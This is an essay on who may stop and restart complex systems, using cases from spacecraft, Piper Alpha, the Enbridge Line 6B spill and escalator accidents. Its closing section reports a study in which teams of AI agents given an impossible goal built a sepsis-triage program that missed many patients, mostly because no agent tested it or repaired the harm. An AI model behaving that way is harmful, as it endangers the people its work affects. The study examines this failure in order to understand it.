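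Controllers on the ground have the authority to restart a spacecraft. In January 2004, less than three weeks after landing, Spirit had a flash memory problem and entered a fault mode by itself. Controllers reformatted the memory and sent a software patch to prevent it from overloading again, and Spirit resumed normal work on 5 February, 15 days after they lost contact. The European orbiter Mars Express went into safe mode twice in August 2011 because of computer memory problems, and controllers did not restore full operation until 24 November.

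An automatic rule can detect a symptom, such as a computer that keeps resetting, but several faults may produce the same symptom. Restarting without knowing the cause risks repeating the failure, perhaps with less battery power left. The craft has local data and can act in seconds, while people on the ground have the design documents, test models and colleagues they need to work out what happened. Waiting in safe mode usually loses only observing time, so it makes sense to let the craft decide when to stop and people on the ground decide when to restart.

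Voyager 1 gave an example of this division in October 2026. NASA's Deep Space Network, a set of large antennas around the world, failed to detect the craft's signal in sessions on 18 and 19 October. The signal returned on 20 October, before the team had sent any commands in response. Engineers found that one group of thrusters had gone offline and that fault protection had turned on the backups, but they were still investigating the cause of the silence. A command sent right after the first missed session would have taken about a day to arrive, and the reply another day to return, so the answer would have reached Earth on 20 October at the earliest, after the signal had already returned.

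### Timers that count silence

Safe mode helps only if the craft can still receive commands. If its receiver fails, the ground cannot command it to switch to the spare. Engineers solve this with a *command-loss timer*, which closely resembles an expiring permission. The timer counts down and restarts whenever a valid command arrives. If it reaches zero, the craft's computers treat the silence as a fault in the craft's own equipment and try a list of remedies, such as switching to a backup receiver, trying another antenna or turning towards Earth.

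The timer must be longer than any silence that controllers expect, or it will go off when nothing is wrong. Mars regularly passes almost behind the Sun as seen from Earth, which reduced contact with the rover Opportunity for about three weeks in June and July 2017. A one-week timer would run out during such a period unless controllers lengthened it beforehand. The timer must also be shorter than the time the craft can survive with the fault, which may be years for a broken receiver but only days or hours if the solar panels no longer face the Sun.

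A timer runs out whether the receiver has broken or controllers have forgotten to send a command. In April 1978, the Voyager team was busy with a problem on Voyager 1 and sent Voyager 2 no commands for a week. Voyager 2's timer ran out and needlessly switched the craft to its backup receiver, which turned out to be faulty. The craft later switched back to the main receiver, which soon failed for good. A week later, the timer switched Voyager 2 to the backup again, the only receiver that still worked. Controllers have used it ever since, despite its fault.

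### Manoeuvres that must not stop

Safe mode is a good default during a long cruise, because little changes while the craft waits, but a bad one when the craft must fire its engine to enter orbit around a planet. If the engine stops too soon, the craft flies past and may not get another chance for years.

Controllers on the ground can't supervise the burn either. Suppose a craft 20 light-minutes away has to fire its engine for 25 minutes. When they see the engine start, only five minutes of the burn remain. Any correction they sent then would arrive 15 minutes after the engine had shut down.

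Engineers therefore limit the spacecraft's ability to stop itself during such manoeuvres. They switch off some fault checks or widen their limits, and they program the craft to switch to a backup computer and resume the burn after a fault that would ordinarily put it into safe mode. The reason is partly statistical. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dangerous fault occurs in one burn in 1,000, that the checks detect 99% of such faults, and that they raise a false alarm in 2% of sound burns. About 19 in 20 alarms would then be false. If every alarm stopped the engine, false alarms would cause the loss of far more missions than the faults would.

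In December 1998, NASA's NEAR probe began a burn to match speeds with the asteroid Eros. The on-board software ended the burn almost at once because the ordinary jolt of the engine starting exceeded a limit on sideways acceleration that engineers had set too low. The probe flew past Eros and did not enter orbit until February 2000, 13 months late.

A spacecraft may have no safe state between the start and end of a landing. According to NASA's history, Spirit was descending on a parachute at 70 metres per second while the lander was still unreeling on a tether. It then inflated its airbags and fired its retrorockets. Pausing this sequence to wait for advice would have destroyed the rover.

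### Phobos 1: a wrong command that nothing blocked

Spacecraft also need protection from their operators' mistakes. The Soviet Union launched Phobos 1 on 7 July 1988 to study Mars and its larger moon. In late August, engineers were moving control from a station at Yevpatoria in Crimea to the main flight control centre near Moscow. They expected a break in communications, so they sent a large set of commands to run the craft during it. According to RussianSpaceWeb, a missing digit turned one of these into an instruction to switch off attitude control, the system that keeps a spacecraft pointing the right way.

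The rules required engineers to test commands on the ground before sending them, but the prototype system they used for such tests was not running, and they sent the commands anyway. Nothing on board rejected an instruction that made no sense in flight. By some accounts, the command was meant to turn on a gamma-ray instrument but instead started a prelaunch test program for attitude control. That program ended by switching attitude control off, and engineers had not had time to erase the program from the craft's memory.

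Phobos 1 slowly turned until its solar panels no longer faced the Sun, and its batteries ran down. The Space Review dates the command to 29 August and says that nobody discovered the error until the craft missed a scheduled session on 2 September. (NASA's *Phobos 1* dates the shutdown itself to 2 September.) An operator then admitted the mistake. Controllers kept trying to restore contact until 3 November, when they declared the mission lost. They had some hope that the tumbling craft would turn its panels back to the Sun, but in its most stable position the backs of the panels probably faced the Sun.

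The signal delay contributed little to this loss. Phobos 1 had left Earth less than two months earlier, so a command took minutes at most to reach it. The four-day delay came from W, the wait for the next session. If controllers had checked on Phobos 1 within hours of such a large upload, they might have noticed the drift while the craft could still respond to commands.

The test on the ground and a safeguard on board should have protected the craft from the operator's error. Staff skipped the test, and designers had not provided an adequate safeguard. A one-week command-loss timer would have been too slow, since the craft fell silent within four days. A rule that switched attitude control back on as soon as the panels lost sunlight could have worked, because it would have depended on the craft's condition and not on anyone's messages. Such a rule would take precedence over a ground command.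 Controllers sometimes have good reason to override automatic rules, so a sensible version would let them do so, but only through a separate, deliberate step that a single missing digit could not trigger.

### Voyager 2: a rescue with a date behind it

Thirty-five years later, another team sent a mistaken command, and its spacecraft survived. On 21 July 2023, a series of planned commands inadvertently turned Voyager 2's antenna two degrees away from Earth, JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023) reports. The craft was 19.9 billion kilometres away, so this small error cut off both its data and the commands from the ground, leaving the team no normal way to send a correction.

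The mission's designers had prepared for the antenna to lose its aim. Several times a year, Voyager 2 resets its orientation so that its antenna faces Earth. Unlike a command-loss timer, which acts only after a silence, the reset happens on schedule even if contact has been perfect. The next one was due on 15 October, so controllers could expect contact to resume without their help after 86 days.

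Suzanne Dodd, the programme manager, said that October was a long way off and that the team would try sending commands several times before then, according to Michigan Public (2023). By 1 August, the Deep Space Network had used several antennas together to pick up a carrier signal that was too faint to yield data but confirmed that the craft was working. Its station at Canberra in Australia then sent what JPL called an interstellar "shout", a command for the craft to turn its antenna back to Earth. The command took 18.5 hours to reach the craft, and the reply took another 18.5 hours to return. Data began to reach Earth again at 12:29 a.m. US Eastern time on 4 August, so the command must have left around midday on 2 August. It restored contact 72 days earlier than if the team had waited until October.

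Because the reset was already scheduled, the team would have lost very little if the shout had failed. The two ways of restoring contact were largely independent, since the shout needed a strong signal from Earth and the reset needed only a working clock and program on the craft. However, both relied on the same thrusters and pointing system. A mistaken command that also altered the reset program would have cut off contact and removed one of the ways to restore it. It is therefore safer if routine commands cannot change the programs meant to correct them.

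### Galaxy 15 and the duty to fall silent

Voyager 2 could not receive commands because it was pointing the wrong way. Galaxy 15, a television satellite operated by Intelsat, stopped responding to commands at 09:48 UTC on 5 April 2010, according to *Space Weather Conditions at the Time of the Galaxy 15 Spacecraft Anomaly* (Denig, Green and colleagues, 2010), but its transmitters kept working. It was in geostationary orbit, nearly 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where a command arrives in about an eighth of a second.

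Satellites in this orbit hold assigned positions and share frequencies, so one that drifts while transmitting can interfere with its neighbours' signals. Galaxy 15 began to drift towards the position of another satellite using the same band. In May, Intelsat tried and failed to shut down Galaxy 15's communications equipment, according to the Space.com report *Attempt to Shut Down Zombie Satellite Galaxy 15 Fails*. Neighbouring operators could move their own satellites or change how they sent their signals, but they could not switch off Intelsat's satellite.

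The Radio Regulations are a treaty of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies. They require satellites to carry devices that ensure they stop transmitting immediately on command from the ground whenever the treaty calls for it. National rules put the duty on operators. In the United States, eCFR's *Space station* requires amateur satellites to be able to stop transmitting by remote command whenever the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) orders it. A broader US rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Cessation of emissions*, allows more methods. It requires devices that ensure "definite cessation of emissions" and lists battery life, timers and ground command as examples.

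An order under these rules involves several parties. Suppose an American satellite interferes with one licensed by another country. That country's regulator complains to the FCC and may ask the ITU for help. The FCC orders the American operator to stop the transmissions. The operator's controllers send a command through a ground station, the satellite's receiver picks it up, and an onboard command unit decodes it and switches off the transmitter. The regulators have stop authority but no stop capacity, because neither the ITU nor the FCC can command the satellite. The operator has both, but loses the capacity if the receiver or the command unit fails.

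On Galaxy 15, the failure was in the last part of this chain. Intelsat had already tried to act, so nobody needed to order it to, and a stricter order could not have repaired the satellite. The USGS's *Space Weather Events of April 5, 2010 and the Galaxy 15 satellite* named unusual solar and geomagnetic activity as the probable cause. After the recovery, Intelsat's Toby Nassif said the problem appeared to be in the firmware of the telemetry and command systems, according to Next TV's *Intelsat Regains Control Of Galaxy 15 'Zombie' Satellite*. The two explanations may be compatible, if a disturbance in space triggered a weakness in the firmware.

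The satellite's loss of pointing eventually led to its recovery. Its solar panels turned away from the Sun, and on 23 December its battery ran flat. The command unit then reset, "as it was designed to do", according to Intelsat's statement in SpaceRef's *Galaxy 15 Status Update*, and soon began to accept commands again. Engineers put the satellite into safe mode and prepared to load new command software. *Engineers back in contact with Galaxy 15* (Clark, 2010) reports that the satellite had spent nearly nine months moving along the busy arc of satellites that serve the Americas.

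Loss of power ended the Phobos 1 mission, but Galaxy 15 recovered from it because its power returned and its command unit restarted. Even so, 262 days is a poor result for a stop that the treaty expects to be immediate. The case also shows that battery life is not always a reliable limit on transmissions. It firmly limits a satellite that cannot recharge its battery, but a satellite with solar panels may keep transmitting for years. A timer that restarted the command unit after a week without a valid command might have ended the trouble in April, provided that it ran on separate hardware and the same fault did not disable it.

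Silencing a satellite stops it from disturbing its neighbours' signals, but the satellite still drifts, and somebody must be able to steer it to keep it away from other craft.

### The two generals problem

Delay and broken links raise the more general question of whether two distant parties can ever be sure that they will act together. Computer scientists described the difficulty in 1975, and Jim Gray gave it its usual name, the *two generals problem*, in 1978. In it, two generals camp on opposite sides of an enemy. If both attack at dawn, they win, but if only one attacks, his army is destroyed. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

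The first general sends "attack at dawn" but can't be sure the message arrived, so waits for a confirmation. The second general sends one but can't be sure the first received it, and a lone attack would be a disaster. A confirmation of the confirmation leaves the first general with the same doubt. No scheme of messages can end the doubt.

Suppose a scheme guarantees that the generals either both attack or both stay in camp, whichever messages get lost, and that they stay in camp if no message arrives. Take a case in which a finite number of messages arrive and both attack. If the last of these messages and anything sent after it are lost instead, its sender still receives the same messages as before and so still attacks. The other general must then attack too, because the scheme guarantees joint action. The same argument removes each earlier message in turn, until both generals attack although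 no message has arrived. This contradicts the second guarantee, so no such scheme exists.

The result applies to any two parties who share control of a system and would do harm by stopping only half of it. It holds even over short distances if the link sometimes fails. Sending more copies of a message makes failure less likely but never impossible. If a link loses one message in ten at random, three copies all fail to arrive one time in 1,000, and six copies one time in a million. Jamming or a broken receiver would lose every copy, however many the sender transmitted.

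Spacecraft engineers mostly avoid the problem by having the craft act as soon as a valid command arrives, without waiting until both sides are certain it was received. Ground controllers treat the outcome as unknown until they see the result. This works if nothing terrible happens while only one side has the information, so the craft's default behaviour has to be acceptable for at least the time a signal takes to travel there and back.

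Timers go further, because they make the craft act when commands stop arriving, so the ground doesn't need to get a message through. Suppose the ground sends its last command at time t, the one-way signal delay is L, and the craft has a command-loss timer of length T. The command arrives at t + L at the latest, so the timer must run out by t + L + T, and the ground should see the effect by t + 2L + T. With Voyager 1 a light-day away and a hypothetical seven-day timer, the craft would act within eight days and the ground would know within nine. Neither side has to confirm anything, but both depend on the timer working. This doesn't contradict the proof, which assumes that silence leads to no action.

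Two parties can also protect each other in this way. Suppose each controls half of a system and runs it only while it keeps receiving renewals from the other, each valid for a time T. If the link fails in one direction, the party that no longer receives renewals stops its half when its last one expires, and it also stops sending them. The last renewal it sent arrives within L and lasts for T, so the other half may keep running for up to L + T after the first has stopped. The timers can't remove this gap, but they limit its length, and designers can choose T so that the system can tolerate it. However, anyone who can jam the link for longer than T can force both halves to stop.

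## Oil platforms and pipelines: who sees the danger and who may stop

Operators of oil platforms and pipelines can reach each other almost at once by radio or telephone, but they can still shut down too late. When the Piper Alpha platform burned in the North Sea in 1988, crews on neighbouring platforms could see the fire but waited for orders from shore. When a pipeline burst at Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, a control room in Canada had the authority and the valves to isolate it, but its staff misread the alarms and twice pumped more oil into the broken pipe.

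### Piper Alpha: neighbours who waited for orders

Occidental Petroleum operated Piper Alpha, an oil platform about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. A main pipeline carried Piper's oil to the Flotta terminal in the Orkney Islands. Oil from two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan, joined that pipeline about 20 miles from Piper. Three gas pipelines also connected Piper to Tartan, Claymore and the compression platform MCP-01.

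The pipelines held far more fuel than the Piper Alpha platform, which had about 80 tonnes of oil and gas in its equipment and 160 tonnes of diesel in its tanks. *"Background" to the Piper Alpha Tragedy* (Sylvester-Evans, 1990) lists the contents of each line. Sylvester-Evans managed the Aberdeen office of the firm that investigated the disaster for the Crown. The process safety journal *Loss Prevention Bulletin* reports when the gas lines ruptured.

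| Pipeline from Piper | Operator at the other end | Contents | Time of rupture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, Tartan | Texaco | 450 tonnes | 22:20 |
| Gas, MCP-01 | Total | 1,280 tonnes | 22:50 |
| Gas, Claymore | Occidental | 260 tonnes | 23:20 |
| Oil, Flotta | Occidental | about 70,000 tonnes | between 23:00 and 23:30 |

At about 22:00 on 6 July, condensate, a light liquid that separates from natural gas, leaked and exploded. The blast wrecked the control room. An operator there then pressed the emergency stop, which should have closed the wells and cut the platform off from the main oil line. The gas lines to Tartan and Claymore had separate buttons. Nobody pressed them, but the valves on those lines probably closed when the power failed.

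Piper's emergency stop extended only as far as the platform. Lloyd's Market Association (2025) states that the gas risers, the pipes that climb from the seabed to the platform, had no shut-off valves. Sylvester-Evans, writing closer to the investigation, describes an emergency valve on each pipeline, near the equipment for inserting cleaning tools. But a valve on the platform can't hold back gas escaping from a break further down the riser, because the pipeline's whole contents are on the far side of the valve. Valves on the seabed could have held it back. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recalled in 2018 that management had rejected them as impractical, according to The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha*.

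The neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, could stop adding fuel to Piper's fire from their own ends. Piper's radio operator sent distress calls from 22:04 but had to abandon the radio room four minutes later. Shortly before 22:20, both neighbouring platforms' managers knew about the explosion and the raging fire, but decided to keep producing and wait for orders from Aberdeen. According to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, their crews could see the fire but did not feel they had the authority to shut down without instructions from shore.

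At 22:20 the burning oil broke the Tartan gas line, which at first released about three tonnes of gas per second. Tartan closed its end at around 22:30 and began to release the remaining pressure at about 23:20. Claymore's manager eventually received an order from Aberdeen to shut down production and started to depressurise the gas line to Piper, but had not finished when the line broke at 23:20. Of the 226 people on Piper, 165 died, along with two members of a rescue boat's crew.

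Cullen found the two managers ill-prepared for an emergency on a platform connected to their own. Their delay probably mattered more for the oil fire than for the gas. A report that Occidental commissioned in 1986 had warned that the gas pipelines would take hours to depressurise, so even a stop at 22:01 would have left the Tartan line nearly full when it broke. But Sylvester-Evans considers it possible that Piper's valve on the main oil line did not close fully and that oil flowed back into the fire. If so, Claymore and Tartan helped push it there by keeping up the pressure in the shared line. An earlier stop could have weakened the fire that was heating the Tartan riser and perhaps given the people on board more time. How much more depends on how badly the valve leaked, which nobody could establish because the platform had fallen into the sea.

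Each operator could close only its own pipeline, so the fuel could not be cut off completely until the slowest operator had acted. In effect, any one of them could prevent a full shutdown, although no rule gave it that power.

### Line 6B: seventeen hours and two restarts

Line 6B, a 30-inch pipeline, carried crude oil 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario. Its owner, Enbridge, ran it from a control centre in Edmonton, Alberta. The official account of the pipeline's rupture is *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

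The pipe burst near Marshall at 17:58 on 25 July 2010, while the operator in Edmonton was finishing a planned shutdown that had begun three minutes earlier. The line was then due to stay idle for ten hours. Three alarms reached the operator almost at once. A fourth followed within five minutes, from software that raises an alarm when the measured flow of oil falls too far below the expected flow. The operator's shift lead asked the analyst responsible for that software about the alarm, and the analyst attributed it to column separation, a bubble of vapour that forms where the pressure in a pipeline is too low.

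Column separation and a rupture look similar on a screen because in both cases the pressure is low and oil seems to be missing. Operators fix column separation by pumping in more oil, which is the worst response to a rupture. The ground around Marshall was fairly flat, which made column separation less likely, and the company's records showed no earlier case there. But staff often saw column separation elsewhere, and few had ever dealt with a rupture.

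The alarm then cleared by itself. The software measures missing flow, and nothing flows in a stopped pipeline, so the shutdown removed the clearest sign of the leak. At the shift change, nobody told the incoming shift lead about the alarm.

At 04:04 the new operator started the line as planned. Leak alarms returned within ten minutes, and the pressure downstream of Marshall hardly rose. The operator told a colleague at the Sarnia terminal that the line either had drained during the shutdown or was leaking. By about 05:00 the operator was pumping about 396,000 gallons an hour into the line, but the terminal had received only 71,062 gallons since 04:04. The shift lead had the line shut down at 05:03.

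The analyst told the on-call supervisor that the alarms were false because the software was unreliable during column separation. The supervisor advised trying again. The Sarnia operator could hardly believe it and raised the possibility of a leak with both shift leads and the analyst, who dismissed it. The second start lasted from 07:20 to 07:52 and went no better than the first.

An operator on the third shift noticed the sharp drop in pressure recorded the previous evening. At 10:16 a shift lead asked the regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager thought this unnecessary because nobody had phoned to report a leak, and was content to let the control centre restart the line.

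People in Marshall had been calling the local emergency number since 21:25 the previous evening. Firefighters searched for a natural gas leak, found none and left at 22:54. Dispatchers told later callers that the fire service had already investigated, and no dispatcher contacted Enbridge. At 11:17 a gas utility worker who had found oil in a creek phoned Enbridge staff in Edmonton. They closed valves on both sides of the break at 11:18, 17 hours and 20 minutes after the rupture.

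NTSB investigators estimate that the two restarts put 683,436 gallons into the broken pipe, or 81% of the 843,444 gallons released, although the line ran for only 91 minutes of the 17 hours. The original stop would have limited most of the damage if the line had stayed shut down.

The operators had final authority to stop the flow without fear of reprisal. The analyst had no such authority, but everyone treated the analyst's diagnosis as a decision. Under their written instructions, analysts were supposed to report that the software was unreliable and let the operator decide whether to start the line. Control room staff expected the analyst to call each alarm "valid" or "false", and took "false" as permission to continue. The NTSB compares this to a ship's officer who lets a more experienced helmsman navigate.

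In 1991 Enbridge staff mistook a rupture in Minnesota for column separation and instrument error, and pumped oil into the broken line for more than an hour. The company then required operators to shut down any line whose abnormal behaviour they could not explain within ten minutes. In 2010 a shift lead instead followed a draft procedure that started the ten minutes only after the estimated time needed to refill the line. One operator told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the limit. If operators had stopped each of the two restarts after ten minutes, they would have pumped about 150,000 gallons of oil instead of about 683,000, based on the average pumping rate of the two restarts.

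### Why the right to stop needs a sequence

Anyone can press the stop button on an escalator with little risk, but a process plant has to stop in a particular order. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of powers to halt machines and AI systems, Perez (2026) distinguishes these two kinds of interruption as the simple stop and the sequenced shutdown.

Moving liquid shows why the order matters. If someone shuts a valve suddenly, the oil behind it has to come to rest, and its momentum turns into pressure. The rise is roughly

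ΔP = ρ × c × v,

where ρ is the density of the liquid, c is the speed at which a pressure wave travels through the pipe and v is the speed of the flow that the valve has stopped. Line 6B carried about 11.9 million gallons a day in 2010, which implies a flow of about 1.2 metres per second. With round figures of 900 kilograms per cubic metre for the density and 1,000 metres per second for the wave, a sudden closure would add about 1.08 million pascals, or 157 pounds per square inch. The highest pressure recorded just downstream of the Marshall pumps before the accident was 486. Slamming a valve shut there at full flow could therefore have taken the pipe briefly to about 640, above its maximum operating pressure of 624.

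To avoid a pressure surge, operators stop the pumps before they block the flow. On 25 July, Enbridge's operator switched off pumps one station after another in the direction of flow, then raised the holding pressure at a downstream control valve. The pipe broke about 45 seconds later. The NTSB blames cracks in corroded steel and says the pressure was normal, so the shutdown sequence was apparently not at fault. But the shutdown itself caused pressure swings, which made it easier for staff to explain the alarms away.

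Other equipment must also be shut down in a particular order. A furnace can overheat if the liquid in its tubes stops moving while the burners are lit, and some chemical reactions speed up if the cooling stops. Gas platforms also need an outlet for their gas. If Piper's crew could not get a condensate pump running, they would have had to stop the compressors and burn off gas they could no longer process. A closed pipeline is still full of fuel under pressure, as Claymore's was when it broke, so closing the valves is only the first step in making it safe. The crew also need power for firefighting pumps, lights and communications while the rest of the plant shuts down.

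A long shutdown sequence adds delay, but it can begin with a step that is fast and safe. On a platform connected to a burning one, that step is to stop producing into the shared line. Releasing the pressure in the gas lines takes longer and can follow. That way, anyone who sees the danger can trigger the first step without knowing how to carry out the rest.

### Testing the remedies

American offshore rules adopted in 2013, after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, give every worker *stop-work authority*, the right to stop work that creates an imminent danger without fear of reprisal. Anyone told to stop must comply at once. The person in charge of the work must make sure it stops in an orderly and safe way, so a worker can call for a stop without knowing the shutdown sequence.

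On Claymore, such a rule might have helped a worker who saw the fire, but only if they realised that Claymore's own production was part of the danger. The rule is written for hazards in the work at hand, and nothing on Claymore itself was going wrong. The rule would have added little in Edmonton, where the operators already had an equivalent right and the person at the controls suspected a leak. They lacked confidence in their own reading of the evidence after an analyst explained it away.

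The same rules require each offshore operator to name one person with *ultimate work authority* over a facility, or over a group of facilities that are attached or working close together. Everyone must know who that person is. In an emergency, that person may take whatever action they judge most effective. The rule prevents two managers from each waiting for the other to act.

Britain had tried much the same idea before Piper Alpha. After the Sea Gem rig collapsed in 1965, an inquiry called for an "unquestioned authority" on such rigs, and a 1971 law required a registered manager on every installation. Claymore and Tartan each had one in 1988, and both sought direction from Aberdeen. Putting one person in charge of the whole network might have solved that problem, but the network had several owners, and a manager on Piper could not have directed anyone after losing the radio room. A standing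 instruction would have depended less on communications. It could have required Claymore and Tartan to stop producing into the shared line whenever a connected platform was on fire or had fallen silent, and to investigate afterwards. Silence would then lead to a stop, as with an expiring permission, but some production would be lost each time a radio failed.

California's refinery safety rule, in force since 2017, divides the powers more finely. It lets any employee or contractor refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious injury. They may also recommend that the qualified operator in charge of a unit shut it down, partly or completely, but only that operator has the authority under the rule to order the shutdown. This suits a refinery because an electrician may smell gas before the operator does but may not know which pump to stop first.

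Under California's rule, the operator may still reject a good recommendation. At Enbridge, the Sarnia operator in effect recommended against a second start, and an analyst dismissed the warning. California's rule would have sent the warning to the person at the controls, who also had doubts. That might have been enough, because two people who know they share doubts are harder to persuade than two who each think they are alone. The rule would work better if operators had to check the equipment before refusing a recommendation. On Claymore, the crew's recommendations would have gone to people who were already waiting for Aberdeen.

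A 2022 rule from the US pipeline regulator requires most new or replaced pipelines at least six inches across to have valves that operators can close quickly after a rupture, or equivalent technology. Operators must close the valves as soon as practicable and within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture. Enbridge's staff took about one minute, which would have met this limit because the clock would have started with the telephone call at 11:17, not with the break at 17:58 the day before.

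The rule does address the missing hours, though less firmly. It counts an unexplained pressure loss of more than 10% within 15 minutes as notice of a potential rupture, unless the operator has documented a need for a different threshold. It also requires procedures for determining whether a rupture has occurred. The loss at Marshall would have been hard to ignore under that definition, but staff who thought they could explain it might still have decided that the definition did not apply. At Piper, the location of the valves mattered more than how fast they closed, because only a valve below the fire could have kept the gas in the pipeline.

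### Who may restart, and on what evidence

Both accidents involved a bad restart, and Piper's began with one. Two pumps could send condensate into the main oil line. On 6 July, workers had taken pump A out of service for maintenance, removed its pressure safety valve and covered the open pipe with a blank flange. When pump B stopped at about 21:45, the night crew wanted to restart pump A. Human Factors 101 explains that with both pumps down, Piper, Tartan and Claymore would all have had to shut down.

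Restarting a pump under maintenance required signatures on its permit, the form that authorised the work. According to Sylvester-Evans, a production supervisor signed off the permit for pump A, and the maintenance supervisor signed it a little later. But a separate permit covered the missing safety valve. Staff sorted permits by location, and the valve was on a different level from the pump. They also normally filed suspended permits in another office. The Cullen inquiry concluded that the leak resulted from the simultaneous work on the pump and its valve.

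On paper, the restart had both required approvals. The second signature added little protection because both supervisors relied on the same incomplete form, a common-cause failure. Lloyd's Market Association points out that the operators could not have known the valve was missing without checking in the field. A lock on pump A, with the key held by whoever had removed the valve, would have given them evidence that did not depend on the paperwork.

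Enbridge's procedure for suspected column separation set sound rules for shutdown and restart. If the line had not recovered within ten minutes, the operator had to shut it down and the shift lead had to have field staff look for a leak. If they found none, the line could restart only with the on-call supervisor's permission. Under the separate procedure for leak alarms, however, a restart required a senior person's approval if the alarm was labeled "valid" but no approval if it was labeled "false", so the analyst's choice of word could decide who had authority to restart the line. When the supervisor became involved, the only evidence available was the analyst's explanation.

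A cleared alarm is weak evidence that a system is fit to run, because stopping the system may have cleared it. An absence of complaints is also weak evidence. The regional manager could fairly have relied on it if people near the pipeline had known whom to call. In a 2009 survey, only 23% of respondents from the affected public and 47% of emergency officials considered themselves very well informed about pipelines in their community. A restart needs evidence that someone has checked for the fault using a method that would have detected it.

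Who judges that evidence also matters. Under the American offshore rules, work may resume only when the person with ultimate work authority determines that the danger does not exist or has passed, and someone must record the decision in writing. This stops the people most eager to resume from deciding among themselves, but the person with final authority is usually responsible for production as well. Cullen saw the same conflict of interest in government, where one department oversaw both oil production and offshore safety, and recommended moving safety enforcement to a separate body. A plant can get some of the same protection by giving anyone who has reported a specific danger a veto on running the plant. The veto should lapse once a field check of that danger is complete, so that it cannot stop the plant indefinitely. Under such a rule, the Sarnia operator's warning would have blocked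 the second start, which pumped about 240,000 gallons if it ran at the average rate.

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found that seven contain binding requirements for stopping an AI system. None fully sets out how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

Enbridge could have checked for a leak at Marshall at little cost. It had a maintenance shop in the town, and one of its employees confirmed the oil 24 minutes after the outside call. Suppose an hour's delay cost the company $1 million, an invented and probably high figure, since the oil would only have arrived late. Cleaning up the spill had cost more than $767 million by 2012. If the restarts caused half of that cost, sending someone to look before each restart would have been worth the delay whenever the chance of a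 rupture was above about 1 in 380.

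## Escalators, trains and aircraft: stops nobody gives and orders that conflict

Enbridge's staff had to decide what their alarms meant before they could stop the pipeline. Stopping an escalator requires much less. Anyone may stop one in an emergency, and everyone nearby can, using the red buttons at the top and bottom. The quorum is one, however many people are present. If they acted independently, someone would almost always stop the escalator when there was danger.

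### A button that nobody pressed

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell near the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station in Somerville, just outside Boston. His clothing caught in the machinery and tightened around his throat. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about 12 people walked past before someone called the emergency number roughly 18 minutes later. According to Perez, two people pulled at him briefly and moved on. None of the passersby pressed the nearby stop button, and a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

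If each of 12 people had an independent one-in-two chance of pressing the button, nobody would press it in only about one in 4,000 such accidents. For there to be an even chance that nobody pressed it, each person's chance of pressing it would have to be about one in 18. So either very few people think of the button, or something kept all 12 from using it. They may not have known it was there. The two who pulled at McCluskey were evidently willing to help.

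Another possible cause is *diffusion of responsibility*, in which people feel less obliged to act because others could act instead. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané tested this in 1968 by letting students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Among students who thought they alone could hear it, 85% went for help before the victim fell silent, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it too. If five people each act independently with probability 0.31, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 0.84, so a victim with five witnesses would be no more likely to get help than a victim with one.

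It is hard to say whether this happened at Davis. Twelve people passed in 18 minutes, an average of one every 90 seconds, so some may have had nobody else in sight.

On 31 July a woman fell on the same escalator and her clothing caught in the machinery, according to Elevator World's *MBTA Escalator's Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026). This time the rider ahead pressed the button, WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports, and the woman escaped with a hand injury. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. The transit authority, the MBTA, had already run a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons.

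Two accidents are too few to show that the campaign worked. If it had no effect, and nobody pressed the button in time in one of the two, there was an even chance that this would be the earlier one. A third case adds little. Cambridge Fire Department's *Escalator Safety* (2026) describes an entrapment in June in which passers-by pressed the stop button and the rider was unhurt. Even if the campaign had started by then, the single failure would come first a third of the time by chance. The circumstances also differed. In July the person who pressed the button was on the escalator, just ahead of the victim, while in February people were passing on a parallel staircase before dawn. An entrapment that someone stops within seconds rarely makes the news, so we can't use these reports to estimate how often bystanders act.

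Publicising a stop button also invites misuse. Washington's transit authority at first kept quiet about its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. Perez also cites the British train operator Greater Anglia, which counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018. They caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Preventing a death matters more than avoiding delays of that length, so clear signs and a fine for misuse look better than a hidden button, though a sudden stop can also injure people.

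### Teams of AI agents and a named safety lead

Teams of AI agents allow a more controlled test of diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The researchers made it impossible to meet both goals, so each run showed which one the agents would sacrifice.

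None of the agents had a stop button. But any coder could have tested the finished program, noticed that it was sending patients with sepsis home, and tried to fix it.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. The researchers then had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, seen harm to patients or tried to make a repair. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for those behaviours, which therefore statistically account for 84% of the gap.

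This does not prove that diffusion of responsibility caused 84% of the harm. The researchers randomly assigned runs to a team or a single agent, but they only observed whether agents tested and repaired the program, so something else could have affected both those behaviours and the score. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, and that result fell just short of statistical significance.

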